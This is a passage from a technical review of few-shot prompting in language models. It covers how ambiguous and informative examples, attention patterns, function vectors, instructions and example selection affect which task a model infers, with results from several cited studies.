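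Those larger models gained even less, both averaging 96% with three examples and 97% with ten. Six other models with two to three billion parameters gained between 2 and 10.5 points on four of the tasks. A small Llama 3 model gained the most, going from 40% to 51%. SmolLM2 scored 88% with only three examples, so using a more capable model improved accuracy much more than adding seven examples.

More examples can also make up for missing contextualization, though not on every task. On the past-tense task, the parallel circuit trailed the full model by 35 points with one example, 12 with three and 6 with ten. On the capitals task, the gap only shrank from 57 points with one example to 47 with ten.

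### One unambiguous example or three

In their mixed prompts, Wang and colleagues used one unambiguous example out of 3, two out of 5 and three out of 10, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of prompt length. If a model does better with 10 examples than with 3, the reason could be the longer prompt or the two additional unambiguous examples, such as "make → made".

Bakalova and colleagues varied the mix at two prompt lengths in the past-tense task, so their results help separate these explanations. The table lists these results with those for ordinary prompts, ordered by the number of unambiguous examples.

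| Unambiguous examples | Ambiguous examples | Full model | Parallel circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 62% | 27% |
| 1 | 2 | 66% | 34% |
| 2 | 1 | 98% | 66% |
| 3 | 0 | 96% | 84% |
| 3 | 7 | 95% | 56% |
| 5 | 0 | 93% | 70% |
| 5 | 5 | 98% | 80% |
| 7 | 0 | 96% | 88% |
| 7 | 3 | 98% | 95% |
| 10 | 0 | 99% | 93% |

The full model scores 62% to 66% with one unambiguous example and at least 93% with two or more, regardless of how many ambiguous examples are in the prompt. With three unambiguous examples, it does equally well whether the prompt has three examples in total or ten. Its score rises from 66% when one of three examples is unambiguous to 95% when three of ten are. The proportion is about the same in both prompts, so the improvement seems to come from having three unambiguous examples instead of one.

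We would expect this if evidence multiplies, as in the earlier odds example. If a model instead averaged the evidence from all examples with equal weights, its performance would depend on the share of unambiguous examples, which is highest in the 5-shot prompt and lowest in the 10-shot prompt. It would then do best with five examples and gain nothing from going to ten.

The parallel circuit comes closer to averaging. Adding seven ambiguous examples to three unambiguous ones reduces its accuracy from 84% to 56%. But its accuracy is higher with three unambiguous examples out of ten (56%) than with one out of three (34%), even though the unambiguous share is slightly smaller. One possible reason is that averaging reduces noise. If each example's vector contained the same amount of independent noise, an average of ten would have 55% as much noise as an average of three.

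Giving more attention to the unambiguous examples can show which task they favour without showing how strongly. If those examples get all the attention and their vectors are identical, the average is the same for one example as for three. To represent the strength of the evidence, the model would need another mechanism, such as later examples whose vectors change because they include information from earlier ones.

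The table covers one task and one small model. With two unambiguous examples, the full model's accuracy is already so close to 100% that any further growth in evidence would not show in the table. These accuracies are also not comparable with Wang and colleagues' injection accuracies.

### How attention spreads over longer prompts

Wang and colleagues summarised the attention of the function-vector heads in two numbers for each prompt length. If pᵢ is the share of attention that goes to example *i*, counting only attention to examples, the centre of attention is

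C = Σ i · pᵢ

When attention is equal across all examples, C is 2 for three examples, 3 for five and 5.5 for ten. A value above these means that more of the attention goes to examples near the end of the prompt. The table covers ordinary tasks in Gemma 2 2B. The first number in each cell is for isolated examples and the second is for contextualized ones.

| Task | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
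|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 2.18 → 2.16 | 3.28 → 3.08 | 5.98 → 5.44 |
| Person to sport | 2.03 → 2.12 | 3.13 → 3.07 | 6.05 → 5.39 |
| Park to country | 2.05 → 2.11 | 3.10 → 3.12 | 5.89 → 5.58 |
| Present to past tense | 2.10 → 2.20 | 3.21 → 3.15 | 5.99 → 5.47 |
| English to French | 2.09 → 2.21 | 3.19 → 3.30 | 6.04 → 5.91 |

With three examples, contextualization shifts attention slightly toward later examples on four of the five tasks. With five, the direction varies by task. With ten, attention shifts toward earlier examples on every task, by 0.13 to 0.66 positions, and on four tasks it ends up almost exactly balanced between early and late examples. Contextualization therefore counteracts the bias toward recent examples mainly in longer prompts.

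The other number, normalised entropy, measures how evenly attention is spread:

Ĥ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n

The normalized entropy of attention across the examples is 1 if all *n* examples get equal attention and 0 if one example gets all of it. Attention shares of 60%, 20% and 20% give 0.865. On ordinary tasks with ten examples, the entropy is above 0.99 with or without contextualization. On ambiguous tasks, contextualization lowers the entropy at every prompt length.

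| Ambiguous task | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 0.971 → 0.848 | 0.980 → 0.893 | 0.983 → 0.881 |
| Chinese script | 0.976 → 0.815 | 0.974 → 0.877 | 0.978 → 0.899 |
| English to Japanese | 0.991 → 0.940 | 0.992 → 0.967 | 0.992 → 0.976 |
| English to French | 0.961 → 0.824 | 0.966 → 0.889 | 0.983 → 0.917 |
| Capitalisation | 0.996 → 0.855 | 0.992 → 0.901 | 0.986 → 0.910 |
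| Average fall | 0.12 | 0.075 | 0.07 |

In their text, Wang and colleagues report average falls of 0.08 to 0.15, somewhat larger than these figures imply. Either way, the fall is largest with three examples, so the model may appear to select most strongly in short prompts.

Most of that pattern could come from the measure. Suppose a model always gave each unambiguous example three times as much attention as each ambiguous one. With one unambiguous example in three, two in five and three in ten, the entropy would be 0.865, 0.910 and 0.936. It rises even though the preference is constant, because favouring one example out of three makes attention less even than favouring three out of ten. The averages in Gemma 2 2B after contextualization are close to these figures, at 0.856, 0.905 and 0.917. If anything, the lower average at ten examples suggests a slightly stronger preference there.

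In 10-shot past-tense prompts, the unambiguous examples' share of attention rose from 32% to 61%. This is better evidence of selection than entropy, which doesn't measure which examples gain attention.

Contextualized values also change the direction of the function vector more in longer prompts. On ordinary tasks, the cosine similarity between vectors made from isolated and contextualized values was typically above 0.9 with three examples, and it fell steadily with five and ten. A larger change is natural in longer prompts because later examples have more context before them.

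### Two informative examples against eight ambiguous ones

Tong and colleagues use capitals to illustrate the difference between how many examples a prompt has and how informative they are. "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", so the answer for the USA could be either Washington or New York. "Australia → Sydney" and "Turkey → Istanbul" rule out "name the capital". More pairs like the first two would make the prompt longer without making the task clearer.

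They tested this idea on two Qwen3 models, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to name a sport associated with a country, and in the other, a person associated with a company, such as its founder. For each task, they made a pool of ten ambiguous pairs, which fitted several plausible rules. They also made a pool of ten identifying pairs, which pointed more clearly to the intended rule. In the sports task, the identifying pairs used distinctive national or traditional sports. The test questions were the same for both pools.

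| Task | Model | Pool | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 30B | Ambiguous | 12.2% | 15.1% | 16.4% |
| Sports | 30B | Identifying | 17.6% | 41.0% | 55.9% |
| Sports | 235B | Ambiguous | 26.5% | 26.7% | 20.2% |
| Sports | 235B | Identifying | 42.1% | 54.2% | 60.2% |
| People | 30B | Ambiguous | 73.5% | 77.5% | 82.0% |
| People | 30B | Identifying | 90.8% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
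| People | 235B | Ambiguous | 71.3% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| People | 235B | Identifying | 94.0% | 93.1% | 84.5% |

Two identifying examples led to higher accuracy than eight ambiguous ones in all four comparisons, although the difference was only about one point for the smaller model on sports. On sports, the gap between the pools grew with the number of examples, as Tong and colleagues write that it generally does, and reached about 40 points for both models. On the people task, it stayed near 17 points for the smaller model and shrank from 23 to 20 for the larger one.

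Each pool had only ten pairs, so any two 8-shot prompts from the same pool share at least six pairs, and the results depend heavily on which ten the experimenters chose. The pools also differ in more than ambiguity. A list of traditional sports shows a model what kind of sport to name, which could help even if the model never inferred the exact rule.

An artificial task avoids both problems. Tong and colleagues trained five small two-layer transformers to tell addition, subtraction and multiplication apart, all modulo 17 (keeping only the remainder after division by 17). The inputs 0 and 0 give 0 under all three operations, so that example is completely ambiguous. The identifying examples came from the 242 input pairs for which the three results differ. Addition was always the intended task, and 5% of the outputs were wrong. Each correct identifying example favours addition over either rival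 by 304 to 1.

The experimenters varied the prompt length and the probability that an example was identifying. The next table groups their results by the expected number of identifying examples. Each cell gives the average task error, with the total number of examples in brackets. Guessing among the three operations would give an error of 67%.

| Expected identifying examples | All identifying | Half identifying | A quarter identifying |
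|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% (1) | 57% (2) | 56% (4) |
| 2 | 35% (2) | 44% (4) | 45% (8) |
| 4 | 18% (4) | 25% (8) | 29% (16) |
| 8 | 6% (8) | 11% (16) | 13% (32) |
| 16 | 1% (16) | 3% (32) | 5% (64) |

Error depends far more on the share of examples that are identifying than on the total number of examples. With eight examples, the error is 6% if all of them are identifying and 45% if only a quarter are expected to be. The 45% figure is closer to the error with two identifying examples alone than to 6%.

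Part of the remaining differences within a row is due to chance rather than any harm from ambiguous examples. If each of eight examples has a one in four chance of being identifying, one prompt in ten contains no identifying examples. An ideal Bayesian learner has an error of 7.5% on prompts sampled this way, against 0.7% with two guaranteed identifying examples. This gap is about 7 points, compared with 10 points for the trained models, so the ambiguous examples themselves may have added little to the models' error.

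### AmbiBench

In 2022, Tamkin and colleagues measured the effect of adding examples one at a time. AmbiBench pairs its six features: human subject with indoor location, religious leader with male pronoun, and proper noun with negation.

The models included four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 (ada, babbage, curie and davinci, from smallest to largest), versions of these that OpenAI had trained further with human feedback, and two models from other developers. Each model went through 720 sequences of 20 sentences. It predicted each sentence's label and then saw the correct one, so each sequence measured accuracy after 0 to 19 examples. Paid participants did the same task online, with a new person for every sequence so that nobody could carry over knowledge from an earlier one.

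The best models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, did better than the participants. Both are large and had extra training with human feedback, and neither size nor the training was enough alone. Without the training, davinci did worse than the smaller curie, and curie did worse with the training than without it. The participants did about as well as curie and Jurassic-1 Jumbo, a model with 178 billion parameters. Tamkin and colleagues caution against calling the best models' performance superhuman, since people may tire or lose concentration over 20 sentences.

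The ideal learner, which beat all the models, guesses until the examples identify the feature and then answers perfectly. If the two features vary independently, its expected accuracy after *n* examples is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, or 87.5% after three, 96.9% after five and 99.9% after ten. A truly ideal learner would do a little better, so the models fell further short of ideal than the comparison suggests. Even before the examples identify the feature, both features predict the same label for half of the new sentences. A truly ideal learner would get those right and guess only on the rest, which would raise the expected accuracy to 93.8% after three examples and 98.4% after five.

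Tamkin and colleagues also tested whether an instruction could replace further examples. They gave two examples, one per label, which didn't show which feature determined the label. When the instruction named the feature, people were perfect on all but one task and the two best models came close, while the other models did poorly. When it didn't, people and many models scored about 50%, as they should. On the negation task, however, people scored 100% without being told the feature. They apparently assumed that a "not" mattered, which helped only because the experimenters had chosen that feature.

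The models struggled with ambiguity partly because of how they were trained. Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned davinci on 272 prompts from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two. It matched text-davinci-002 on features it had never seen in training, and seemed to do better over the first eight examples. A control version, trained on similar prompts in which only one feature varied, did not improve, so the gain evidently came from training the model to tell two possible tasks apart. Ambiguous prompts in OpenAI's human-feedback data might also explain why text-davinci-002 did well, but OpenAI did not release that data.

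### The same heads with a stronger signal

Extra examples might activate additional parts of a model or strengthen the parts already active. Wessel (2026) tested this in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, using patterns of arbitrary words so that a model can't rely on their meanings. In one rule the third word repeats the first ("cat dog cat"), and in the other it repeats the second ("cat dog dog").

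One example is enough to distinguish the two rules, but Gemma 2 2B needed more to follow the first rule reliably. It did so 17% of the time after one example, 93% after four and 99% after ten. It followed the second rule 57% of the time after one example, so it also seems to prefer repeating the more recent word. A single example fits many rules outside the experiment too, such as "end with any word", so the low scores do not necessarily mean that the model ignored the example.

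Wessel then traced a known three-stage circuit through prompts with one to ten examples. Heads in the first stage represent words as variables, those in the second apply the pattern of variables to the new line, and those in the third retrieve the actual word. In Gemma 2 2B, mostly the same heads had the strongest effects in each stage at every prompt length, but their effects grew with more examples. The strongest second-stage head's score rose from 0.9 to 7.4, and the strongest third-stage head's from 1.3 to 7.0. Both these effects and accuracy rose most between two and four examples. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern. In Qwen3 4B, the ranking of the strongest heads changed more often.

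Patching showed that the circuit could already work in short prompts. Replacing its activations in a 1-shot prompt with those from a 10-shot prompt raised accuracy on the first rule from 17% to 88%. Replacing only the third stage's activations, which might simply carry the answer, raised it to 67%, so the earlier stages also contributed. In prompts with no examples, patching in activations from seven second-stage and nine third-stage heads raised accuracy from 1% to 56%. The same prompt could produce either rule's answer, depending on which rule was used in the prompt that supplied the activations.

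A function vector from 10-shot prompts worked even better, raising accuracy on the first rule to 86% when added to a prompt without examples. When Wessel disabled the third-stage heads, accuracy fell to 13%, so the vector supplies the rule and later heads turn it into a word.

These results suggest that the first few examples mostly strengthen the input to mechanisms the model already has, which would explain why accuracy can rise steeply after the rule is clear. However, Wessel injected the vector at 25 times its original strength. The search also compared prompts with different rules, so it could miss heads that support both. In the mixed past-tense prompts, the examples do not all favour the same task, so adding more would strengthen the signal for the intended task only if the added examples favour it.

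### When extra examples stop helping

Accuracy has a ceiling, so gains must shrink as a model approaches it, even if each example adds as much evidence as the last. Wang and colleagues suggest that gains may also level off because, once a few informative examples have produced a strong function vector, further examples mostly repeat what it already contains. If the vector is an equal average of the examples' contributions, a fourth example supplies 25% of it and an eleventh supplies 9%. Wang and colleagues offer this explanation as a possible link to results on long prompts but did not test it directly.

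The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on the people task fell from 94.0% with two identifying examples to 84.5% with eight. Scores varied by four to five points between the five repetitions, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Misleading examples don't explain the decline well either, because the smaller model's examples came from the same pool and its score rose from 90.8% to 99.0%. Tong and colleagues do not discuss the decline. They counted only exact matches with one expected name, so a model that began to name another founder, or to write the same name differently, would have lost points without misunderstanding the task.

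Tong and colleagues also gave both models between 1 and 50 worked additions before a fixed question whose answer was 1345. When every example had a plus sign, the larger model's confidence in the correct digits barely changed as the prompt grew. When every example had a multiplication sign but still showed the sum, confidence was low at first and recovered with more examples. When the sign varied at random between multiplication, division and subtraction, confidence stayed low and unstable even in long prompts.

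The outputs were sums in all three cases, so more examples could help a model overcome a misleading sign that stayed the same, but not one that kept changing. A model can learn that "×" means addition in this prompt. If the next example uses "/" instead, its answer supports addition but its sign suggests a different operation.

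## Making the intended task clear

A misleading sign in the examples can lower a model's accuracy, and a sentence that names the task can raise it. In the odds formula, an instruction counts as more evidence. Suppose again that the prior odds are 9 to 1 for copying, and that "Give the past tense" is 1,000 times as likely to precede past-tense examples as copying examples. The odds become about 111 to 1 for the past tense, even if every example fits both tasks equally well, as "let → let" does.

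An instruction can also mislead. Tong and colleagues consider wording that never appeared with the intended task in training, such as the Indian English "revert" for "reply", which may appear in training data mainly in computer code, where it means "undo". Under some assumptions about how the model handles unfamiliar wording, they prove that one such instruction shifts the odds by a fixed factor, while the evidence from informative examples keeps growing as more are added. If the instruction favoured copying by 10,000 to 1, three pairs like "make → made", each favouring the intended task by 95 to 1, would outweigh both the instruction and the prior, but no number of neutral pairs would.

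### Heads for instructions and heads for examples

The formula treats instructions and examples as the same kind of evidence, but a model may process them separately. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended the function-vector method to instructions. They had Llama 3.1 405B write instructions for about 50 simple tasks and kept the five that worked best for each task and model. They searched for the important heads as Todd and colleagues did, but in their uninformative prompts they replaced the shuffled examples with text such as an encyclopedia passage or an instruction for another task.

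Adding one of the resulting vectors to a prompt with neither examples nor an instruction raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had only seven heads in common in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. This overlap is small but larger than expected by chance, since two random sets of 20 would share less than one head on average.

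Adding both vectors usually gave higher accuracy than adding either alone, which gives some support to the common practice of writing an instruction above the examples. However, adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger intervention rather than extra information. The two vectors also came from separate prompts, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model is given an instruction and examples together.

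The two sets of heads are not interchangeable. Davidson and colleagues built vectors from the instruction heads' outputs on example prompts, and from the example heads' outputs on instruction prompts. Both worked less well than the ordinary vectors, but those from the instruction heads mostly lost less accuracy. They take this as a sign that learning from examples is more basic to these models, and that later training adds a way of reading instructions using heads that play a minor role in learning from examples.

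The effect of training fits this account. In the OLMo 2 7B family, instruction vectors became more effective after training on sample responses, and again after training on human preferences. Vectors from fully trained models also worked well in three of the base models, but had little effect or slightly reduced performance in the Llama 3.2 base models. Some base models can apparently use a representation of an instruction even though they are poor at forming one themselves. That may be why instructions barely helped the base GPT-3 in Si and colleagues' experiments.

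Yang and colleagues found much more overlap when they looked for a different kind of head. They translated each head's output directly into words and looked for lexical task heads, whose output includes words that describe the task. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one head produced "cities" both for "The capital city of Japan is" and for a prompt that only listed England with London and Korea with Seoul. On average across 17 tasks, 73% of lexical task heads were shared between instruction and example prompts. These heads were largely separate from the function-vector heads.

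The test for a lexical task head is lenient, because a head passes if its top ten words include a suitable one in at least 10% of the prompts. Instructions also contain words like "capital city", which a head might copy. The example prompts are better evidence because they contain no such words. Yang and colleagues also scaled up the heads' average outputs and inserted them into bare prompts such as "Japan:". Depending on the task, this recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, whether the outputs came from instructions or examples. Outputs from prompts about a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have this effect.

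The two results are compatible. Function-vector heads and lexical task heads both affect the answer, and instructions and examples seem to share more lexical task heads than function-vector heads.

### Competing tasks

Researchers can also use lexical task heads to look for a rival task inside the model. In the prompt that pairs Hwasong-6 with North Korea, fewer heads represented "producer" than in a prompt with clearer examples, and their output was weaker. Heads for "country" became more active. Yang and colleagues corrected some wrong answers by strengthening the heads for the intended task, but they did this on failed prompts in general, so the result doesn't directly prove that the rival task caused the error about the Bluesmobile.

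The effect on accuracy was greatest in a task with lists of two numbers. Given "[2, 5] → 2" and "[3, 4] → 4", the model chose the even number from new lists 94% of the time. When the second example was "[4, 3] → 4" instead, it did so 0% of the time, so swapping two digits in one example changed nearly every answer. Yang and colleagues count the 0% as failure, but it is better described as a complete preference for the first number, because the reversed list fits both "choose the even number" and "choose the first number".

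Models do not always follow an instruction when the examples contradict it. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) gave 13 models an instruction, such as to answer in a particular language, followed by up to 50 model turns that showed a different pattern. The average rate of following the instruction ranged from 1% to 99% across models, and standard measures of capability were poor predictors of it. Someone who adds an instruction to a few-shot prompt should therefore check that every example is consistent with it.

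### Rewriting one prompt

Here is an underspecified 3-shot prompt for the past tense:

```
let  → let
put  → put
hit  → hit
swim → ?
```

Copying and the past tense both fit, and so does the past participle, the form that follows "have", because "let", "put" and "hit" are also past participles. The table shows which of these tasks fit when the third line changes, leaving aside contrived rules such as "replace k with d".

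| Third line | Tasks that still fit | Possible answers for "swim" |
|---|---|---|
| hit → hit | Copying, past tense, past participle | swim, swam, swum |
| make → made | Past tense, past participle | swam, swum |
| go → went | Past tense | swam |

Swapping in "make → made" rules out copying the input as the intended task, but not giving the past participle, because "made" is both the past tense and the past participle. "Go → went" rules out both, since the past participle is "gone".

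One such line is logically enough to identify the task, but models don't always infer it. Gemma 2 2B did much better with two informative verbs out of three than with one, so replacing "put → put" as well would be sensible. Adding the words "past tense" at the top of the prompt could also help a model trained on instructions, as naming the feature in the instruction helped the best models in AmbiBench.

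### Choosing examples the model would get wrong

A common way to pick examples automatically is to retrieve those whose text most resembles the query input. Gao, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Ambiguity-Aware In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, argued that this ignores what the model is confused about. Their method starts by asking the model to classify the input without examples and noting its two most probable labels. It then goes through a labelled collection in order of similarity and applies up to three filters:

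1. The example's correct label is one of those two.
2. The model misclassified the example when it had no demonstrations.
3. The wrong label it gave is also one of the two.

For the comment "Ok! I like making friends", the model was uncertain whether the label should be "love" or "joy". Ordinary retrieval selected comments about friends, only one of which was labeled "love" or "joy", and the model answered "joy". It correctly answered "love" when any version of the new method chose the examples.

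Gao and colleagues tested two sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM 2 on classifying film reviews by five grades of sentiment, comments by 28 emotion labels and sexist posts by four categories. They measured macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results over the labels. The first filter raised macro F1 by an average of 1.5 points over ordinary retrieval, the first two by 2.2 and all three by 2.6. With all three, the smaller model gained 3.9 points and the larger gained 1.4. However, the smaller model had scored 1.3 points lower with ordinary retrieval than with no examples, so a third of its gain only made up for that loss.

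Part of the improvement may come from showing the model the right label more often, since models tend to copy labels from the examples. The chosen examples had the same label as the query input 44% of the time, compared with 31% for ordinary retrieval. This can't explain all of the improvement, because the second and third filters raised the smaller model's score while mostly making matching labels slightly less common.

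The method needs a labelled collection and a first guess that includes the correct label in its top two. If the correct label is missing from those two, every example steers the model towards a wrong one. The method also addresses a narrower problem than the past-tense prompt does, because the task of naming an emotion is already clear and the examples show how to tell similar labels apart.

One way to clarify an ambiguous task is to choose examples for which the candidate tasks give different outputs. Tong and colleagues' comparison of ambiguous example pools with pools that identify the task supports this choice. The objection to relying on similarity has also been raised in robotics, where *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) selects demonstrations by how useful they are for completing the task.

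### Testing inputs on which the tasks disagree

The simplest check on a finished prompt is to try an input for which each candidate task has a different answer. "Swim" distinguishes between copying, past tense and past participle, because the answers are "swim", "swam" and "swum". "Buy" distinguishes only copying from the other two, since both of those give "bought", and "cut" gives the same answer for all three.

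*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applies this idea to eight simple tasks. In four, all the demonstrations have the same answer, and in the others the answers follow a sequence such as 1, 2, 3. The correct answer to the test question breaks the pattern. OLMo 3 7B mostly continued the pattern, and its accuracy on counting letters stayed near 0% throughout training. The 32B version did the underlying task more often, but could suddenly stop doing so during training.

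A similar check works for instructions. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) gives small models the same input twice, once with an ordinary instruction and once with an unusual one. A model that still gives the ordinary answer under the unusual instruction has fallen back on its usual task.

These tests can only distinguish between tasks that someone has thought of. A single test input is weak evidence, because the model may choose a different task for another input. In the capitalisation prompts that Wang and colleagues studied, changing the query input altered which examples the model attended to. Scoring only whether answers are correct can also hide which task the model inferred. For example, "swimmed" is wrong, but it shows that the model inferred the past-tense task.

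### Asking for candidate rules

A model can help find rival rules that the writer missed. *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (Parab, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studied a system that proposes rules before it answers. Each of the 100 tasks applies a hidden rule to a list of numbers, such as putting the distinct numbers in descending order. For each task, GPT-4o wrote 64 possible rules for the examples and condensed them to eight. It then wrote up to eight programs for each rule, ran them on the examples and revised those that failed.

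This procedure solved 48.7% of the test items, compared with 35.9% when GPT-4o wrote a program directly. People solved 52.1%. The procedure needed up to 257 calls to the model for one task.

The correct rule was among the 64 proposals in only 46.4% of trials. Condensing the list then lost 26% of those correct rules, so it would be better to keep the full list and remove only duplicates. The system solved the test item 95.9% of the time when the condensed list included the correct rule, and it often found a program that worked even when the list didn't.

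Some of those successes were misleading. Each trial had only one test item, and 45.4% of the programs that passed it did not implement the true rule. A separate language model call made that judgement, so the figure may be off, but it is a strong reason to use several test inputs. For instance, if the true rule is to sort a list and remove duplicates, a program that only sorts will pass any test without repeated numbers.

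This method has a further weakness as a check on an ordinary few-shot prompt. In the system that Parab and colleagues studied, the program produces the answer, so the written rule determines it. But if a user asks a model which rule the examples show and then runs the original prompt separately, the model may not follow the rule it named. The list of proposed rules is more useful for finding other rules that fit the examples. If two proposed rules both fit every example, the prompt is underspecified, and the user can look for an input on which they give different answers.

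The user will probably have to ask the model whether anything in the prompt is unclear or contradictory. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the best models were good at detecting conflicts between requirements in an instruction, with average F1 scores of 91.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and 87.3% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. But when models carried out such instructions, they rarely mentioned the conflict or asked for clarification.

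### Tracing the deciding example

Input attribution estimates how much each part of a prompt contributed to the answer. If the model used "make → made" to rule out copying, that line should get the highest score. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, using prompts where all but one of the examples fit two rules and the remaining one fits only the intended rule. In one task, "aa → aaaa" could mean adding two letters or doubling the number, and "vvv → vvvvv" shows that it means adding two.

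They tested six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on prompts with 10, 50 or 100 examples. They first trained the models on each task and then analysed only correct answers, so that any failure would be a failure of the attribution method. The most direct method, erasure, hides one example from the model's attention and measures the change:

score(i) = [P(correct | all) − P(correct | without i)] − [P(rival | all) − P(rival | without i)]

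The "rival" is the answer under the other rule. With the invented numbers from the earlier odds example, hiding "make → made" would lower the probability of "swam" from 87% to 10% and raise the probability of "swim" from 9% to about 86%. The score would be 0.77 + 0.77 = 1.54. Hiding "let → let" would change neither probability, so its score would be 0.

The table gives the erasure results for Gemma 2 2B. The second column shows how often the model was right without the deciding example when the first rule was correct. With ten examples, random guessing would rank the deciding example first 10% of the time and in the top two 20% of the time.

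| The two rules | Right without the deciding example | Deciding example ranked first | In the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character at a fixed position, or the odd one out | 98.0% | 56.0% | 58.2% |
| Add letters, or multiply their number | 34.5% | 92.2% | 93.1% |
| Which verb, or which type of object | 100% | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| Verb ends in "-ing", or sentence starts with "The" | 98.0% | 50.0% | 52.5% |
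| Contains an adjective, or is in title case | 68.5% | 51.1% | 59.0% |

Erasure was generally the best method, but on four of the five tasks it ranked the deciding example first only about half the time. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the model's default rule. Each rule was correct in half of the questions, so if the model assumes one rule by default, hiding the deciding example makes no difference in the half where that rule is correct. A method that guessed in that half and always found the example in the other half would succeed 55% of the time, close to the results for the three tasks with a strong default. The adjective task fits this explanation less well, because its default was weaker but the success rate was no higher.

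The other methods had different weaknesses. Gradient methods measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the input. The simplest, which uses only the size of the gradient, usually beat the more elaborate versions and held up well in longer prompts, but gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models. Asking the model to name the most informative example worked better on larger models but worse with more examples. No method was reliable on the last three tasks in the table.

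Total attention was also a poor guide, although Wang and colleagues found more attention on the unambiguous examples. They looked only at function-vector heads at the last position, whereas Ye and colleagues summed attention much more broadly, which may have hidden the pattern in the relevant heads.

Erasure is also less informative when more than one example in the prompt settles which task is intended. In the invented case, hiding one of two unambiguous pairs would lower the probability of "swam" only from 95% to 87%. Both pairs would get low scores, even though the model would copy the verb if both were missing. Hiding them together would reveal their effect, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the length of the prompt.
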